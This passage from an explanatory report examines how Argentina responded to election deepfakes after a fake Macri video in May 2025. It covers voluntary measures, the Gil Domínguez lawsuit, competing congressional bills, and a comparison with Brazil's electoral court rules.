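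The public defenders' bulletin contains no ruling on the Macri video either, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the bulletin includes only selected rulings from federal courts.

As of December 2026, no named suspect, charge, dismissal or conviction over the video is publicly known. The investigation may still be open, or prosecutors may have shelved the complaint without announcing it.

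## Attempts to get new rules before and after the October 2025 election

When the Macri video appeared, Argentina had no law written for election deepfakes. The authorities relied on Article 140 and on voluntary measures, most of them from the National Electoral Chamber. After the May vote, a constitutional lawyer sued the national government for stronger protection before the October election, and members of Congress proposed several bills. As of December 2026, neither effort is known to have produced a binding Argentine rule on election deepfakes.

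### The voluntary measures

The Chamber's register of official accounts dates from 2018. In the decision that created it, the judges wrote that online manipulation is hard to counter because it is scattered and happens in the same places real users talk.

Since 2019, parties, press associations, platforms and parliamentary blocs have signed a Digital Ethics Commitment for national elections. Gonzalez noted in his opinion on the lawsuit that X, TikTok and Google were among the signatories in 2025. The companies agreed to cooperate with the authorities "within the framework of their possibilities and tools" while respecting freedom of expression. That wording lets each company decide how much to do and how quickly.

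In 2024 the Chamber added an AI unit to look for tools that can detect false content and limit its spread. It is not publicly known whether the unit acted on the fakes of May or October 2025. Federal electoral prosecutors also run an online complaints portal. Gonzalez wrote that the overwhelming majority of the portal's reports about breaches of electoral silence concern social networks, platforms and messaging apps.

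The Digital Ethics Commitment covers national elections, so it would not have applied to the city vote in May even if X had already signed.

### The Gil Domínguez lawsuit

On 4 August 2025, twelve weeks before the national election, Andrés Gil Domínguez filed an amparo, a fast court action to protect a constitutional right. He acted as a voter on behalf of all voters and cited the fake videos of Macri and Lospennato as evidence that deepfakes interfere with the right to choose freely.

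He asked the court to order seven measures, which the law firm Marval lists in English in *Class Action Injunction on Use of Deepfakes During Elections* (2025):

- rapid removal of fake content
- mandatory labels on AI-generated content
- penalties for offenders and malicious accounts
- geographic blocking and cooperation with foreign platforms
- preservation of evidence and criminal complaints
- transparency and public oversight
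- a digital right of reply

María Servini, the federal judge for electoral cases in the capital, ruled on 7 August that the claim did not qualify for the special amparo that the National Electoral Code offers voters. She gave the government five days to respond to the claim under a different fast-track procedure.

The government replied on 20 August and asked her to reject the claim. It argued that the courts run elections and the executive only assists them, so it had no power to adopt the measures. It said several of them would affect people's rights and therefore needed legislation. It also argued that Gil Domínguez had shown only hypothetical harm and that too little time remained before the vote.

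The argument that the government lacked the powers was strong for some of the measures, because a ministry cannot create penalties or make every platform label AI content without a law. The argument that there was too little time was weaker. The government made it more than nine weeks before the election, when it could still have written to the platforms or warned the public.

In his opinion of 29 September, Gonzalez asked Servini to grant the amparo and considered Gil Domínguez a suitable representative for voters, but the orders he proposed were much milder than the seven measures. He wanted the government to report what it had done to inform voters about the new paper ballot and about the misuse of AI. He also wanted it to say whether it had told platforms and traditional media about Argentina's campaign rules and electoral crimes, and to tell them if it had not. He suggested that Servini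 invite the executive to sign the Digital Ethics Commitment.

He mainly emphasized prevention and holding people responsible after they had deceived voters. He wrote that he did not want to demand the impossible, and he did not ask for mandatory labels, new penalties or a removal system. But he found the government's assurance that it already followed the rules insufficient, calling it an obvious thing to say.

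Servini's ruling became public only days before the vote. According to Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2025), a legal newsletter dated 23 October, she gave the National Electoral Directorate, the government office that helps organise national elections, 24 hours to report what it had done to prevent deepfakes from confusing voters. As the newsletter describes it, the order did not impose new measures.

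Neither the Directorate's report nor any appeal has come to light. Even a prompt and detailed answer would have reached the judge about two days before the polls opened, leaving her little time to order anything else, partly because the case had taken so long. Gil Domínguez had used a procedure meant for urgent cases, but it still took more than eleven weeks to produce a request for information.

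### The fakes of October 2025

New deepfakes circulated before the national election of 26 October. In one, Jorge Taiana, who led the Peronist list for national deputies in Buenos Aires province, appeared to withdraw. In another, Macri appeared to support Provincias Unidas, an alliance backed by several provincial governors.

The Taiana video, like the one in May, falsely announced a withdrawal, but it targeted a different party. A fake video of Macri could now also hurt Milei's party, LLA. PRO and LLA were now allies in the city, so voters who believed that Macri preferred Provincias Unidas might have abandoned their joint list. Those who had treated the May video as harmless now had a practical reason to worry about the technique.

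The official response is poorly documented. The OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* reports that the videos prompted judicial investigations into possible breaches of electoral law, but it is a short AI-generated summary that names no court, suspect or result. It is unclear whether a judge ordered any platform to delete either video, or whether the signatories of the Digital Ethics Commitment acted on their own.

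### The bills in Congress

Two bills in the Cámara de Diputados cite the Macri video as a reason to change the law, but they approach the problem differently. Maximiliano Ferraro sponsored *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial* (bill 3728-D-2025) with fellow deputies Juan Manuel López, Mónica Frade, Paula Oliveto Lago, Marcela Campagnoli and Victoria Borrego. Pamela Calletti was the only signatory of *Modificacion del Codigo Nacional Electoral* (2025).

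| | Ferraro's bill | Calletti's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | Using AI to influence an election by plausibly impersonating candidates, party representatives or others with a direct public role, or by inventing statements or events | Creating, promoting or spreading false or misleading AI-made content about candidates, parties, voting or results in order to sway voters or damage the election's legitimacy |
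| Prison terms | Two months to two years for deceiving voters with AI; up to three years if a candidate spreads the content or it is part of a planned disinformation campaign | One to three years for impersonating a candidate or public authority; up to four if the content spreads through social networks, bots or organised campaigns |
| Removal | By court order, which must identify the exact content; no deadline | A federal electoral judge may order immediate removal, within 24 hours at most |
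| Platform duties | Comply with court orders | Label AI-made election content, identify and remove false content, and help the electoral courts find patterns of disinformation |
| Satire | Protected if it is evident and not designed to deceive | No exception |

Ferraro's bill gives more protection to lawful speech. If a post's nature is in doubt, freedom of expression takes priority and the post should stay online, although its author may still face legal consequences later. The sponsors endorsed the Electoral Tribunal's order of 18 May as a model for removal. They also said their bill provides for warnings on AI-made content, but none of its articles requires one.

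Some of the conduct the bill bans is still vague. One clause covers AI content that simulates unauthorised people exercising public functions and affects "institutional trust". Another covers people who were grossly negligent about whether a post was true, if the post could really influence voters. This second clause is broader than Article 140, which requires direct intent, though the bill's prison clause still requires deceit.

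Calletti's bill is harsher and less precise. Its increased penalty for spreading a fake through social networks would apply to nearly every case, since most fakes circulate there. People convicted of impersonation would also be barred from public office for twice the length of their sentence.

Her removal clause refers to content that could affect the election and is false, manipulated "or" made with AI. Read literally, it would let a judge delete an honest AI-made advertisement, such as the one with the singing woman that Adorni published in May. Her impersonation offence may be too narrow for the case that inspired it. Macri was neither a candidate nor a public official in May 2025, so the fake of Lospennato would fit the offence more easily than the fake of Macri.

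Lawand describes several other proposals. Julio Cobos introduced a bill on 23 May 2025, five days after the city vote, with support from Peronists, Radicals and members of LLA. It would ban deepfakes, require labels and make platforms delete manipulated videos within 48 hours of a complaint during the sixty days before an election. Oscar Agost Carreño's bill of 26 June would disqualify candidates who take part in AI manipulation, along with the rest of their list. Disqualifying the whole list could be a powerful deterrent, but it would also punish candidates who knew nothing about the fake and the people who wanted to vote for them.

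Three more bills propose labels, shared liability for candidates and platforms, and a national register of AI-generated election content. Bill 5945-D-2025, by national deputy Marziotta (2025), covers more than elections. It would create a fast court procedure for people whose image or voice is imitated with AI without their consent.

In June 2026, Lawand reported that the election bills he had reviewed were still in committee. Neither Ferraro's nor Calletti's bill is known to have advanced, and no law against election deepfakes is known to have passed since then. The city's own electoral code, which governed the May election, is not known to have changed either. Ferraro and Calletti both proposed amending the national code, so passing either bill would not by itself determine the rules for the next city election.

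### Brazil's ban

Brazil acted sooner because its Superior Electoral Court can issue binding campaign rules without waiting for Congress. In February 2024 the court banned the use of synthetic audio or video of a person to help or harm a candidate. It also required campaigns to label other AI-made material. During the election period, platforms share legal liability if they do not immediately take down certain illegal content, including electoral disinformation. A candidate who breaks the deepfake ban can lose their registration or, if elected, their office.

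The court first applied these rules in the municipal elections of October 2024. Lawand reports that the court's alert system received 5,250 warnings about electoral disinformation, forwarded 2,127 to platforms and led to concrete action by public bodies in at least 70 cases. These figures show that the court had a working channel to the platforms, but they don't include how many posts the platforms deleted or how quickly. Lawand, who is affiliated with São Paulo's regional electoral court, considers the Brazilian system far more capable than Argentina's.

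Brazil's electoral court tightened its rules for the 2026 general election. *Brazil's Electoral Court Tightens Internet and AI Rules for 2026 Vote* (Mann, 2026) lists a deepfake ban, mandatory labels, a 72-hour blackout and new duties for platforms. The court also signed voluntary partnerships with platforms in July (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, *Eleições 2026*, 2026), so it did not rely on the threat of liability alone.

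The most prominent test was a video that openly used AI. On 25 July, an AI avatar of former president Jair Bolsonaro endorsed his son Flávio at their party's convention. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brazil is defining what a deepfake is, five weeks before it votes*, Bolsonaro was under house arrest after his conviction for leading a coup attempt, and the avatar was used to campaign despite a ban on his communications.

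The court voted 4–3 on 1 September not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro. Savarese (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*, reported that the majority regarded the video as material for a private event before the official start of his candidacy, not as a political advertisement for the public. The judges also used the case to define a deepfake, and the majority required a degree of realism and plausibility, Coura (2026) reported in *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake*. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), the content must be realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the ban applies only to electoral propaganda.

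This definition protects obvious cartoons and parodies, but it came about a month before the first round on 4 October, so parties had spent much of the year without knowing exactly what the ban covered. More than fifty pending cases could depend on the definition, including some about videos that simulated political support, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes* (2026).

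Under the realism requirement, the people who posted the Macri video could have argued that it was too crude for the ban to apply. A court would then have had to decide how realistic a video must be for the ban to cover it.

By 21 October 2026, the court had registered 804 technology-related cases about the presidential race, compared with 325 in 2022, according to Meio News' *TSE bate recorde com 804 ações na reta final do 2º turno* (2026). The total includes disputes over WhatsApp channels as well as deepfakes. The increase could reflect more violations, more complaints under the stricter rules or campaigns using the court against each other, so it does not show whether the ban deterred anyone.

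The heaviest penalties also take longer than requests to remove posts. Twelve investigations into abuse of power could lead to politicians losing their office, but lawyers close to the campaigns expected judgments nearer to the 2030 election.

Shortly before the runoff of 25 October, the court went beyond ordering removals and barred two politicians, Nikolas Ferreira and Pablo Marçal, from making false posts until the vote, with a fine of US$20,000 for each one (Morales, 2026, *Brazil Court Bars False Posts Before Vote*). Unlike deletion, such an order can work before a falsehood spreads. But it restricts future speech, and anyone facing a large fine may also avoid true or debatable claims.

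### Applying the rules to the night of 17 May

PRO complained at 22:57 on Saturday, nine hours before the polls opened. Under Cobos's bill, a platform with 48 hours to respond could have left the video online until Monday night. Calletti's 24-hour limit would have expired late on Sunday, after voting had ended, unless the judge set a shorter one. Ferraro's bill sets no deadline, so the speed of the response would depend on the judge.

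None of these bills would therefore have guaranteed faster removal than the Electoral Tribunal's order, which gave X two hours. Ferraro's bill would have given judges in national elections a much clearer legal basis for such an order, but its exception for satire could have slowed them down. They would have had to consider whether the video was an evident joke, which the Tribunal did not do.

Brazil's rules would have had a better chance of stopping the video before 08:00, because they would have given X a reason to act as soon as it learned of the fake, without waiting for a court order. The ban in the 72 hours before the vote might also have helped, if it covered new AI-made campaign material. But a company that risks liability for leaving a post online, and risks little by deleting one, will tend to delete lawful parody too. A blanket ban would also have stopped honest AI-made advertisements.

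Labels would probably have done little. Anyone who wanted voters to believe the video had no reason to mark it as artificial, and X could have labeled it only after detecting it. The threat of prison or disqualification might have discouraged some people, but Article 140 and the ban on campaigning during electoral silence already existed, and several of the accounts used pseudonyms.

Lawand points out that none of the Argentine bills would create a specialised body that could look for fakes without waiting for a complaint. In May, such a body could have saved hours by checking Lospennato's candidacy as soon as the video appeared. The risk to lawful speech would be small if the body acted only on claims that official records contradict, such as a false report that a candidate has withdrawn or a wrong voting date.

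Gil Domínguez requested the preservation of account data, which PRO had also sought in May. This would have kept evidence that prosecutors might need without removing any posts, though it would also have left the video online before the vote. The main drawback would be for anonymous users who had done nothing wrong, so a court should still decide when investigators may see the data.
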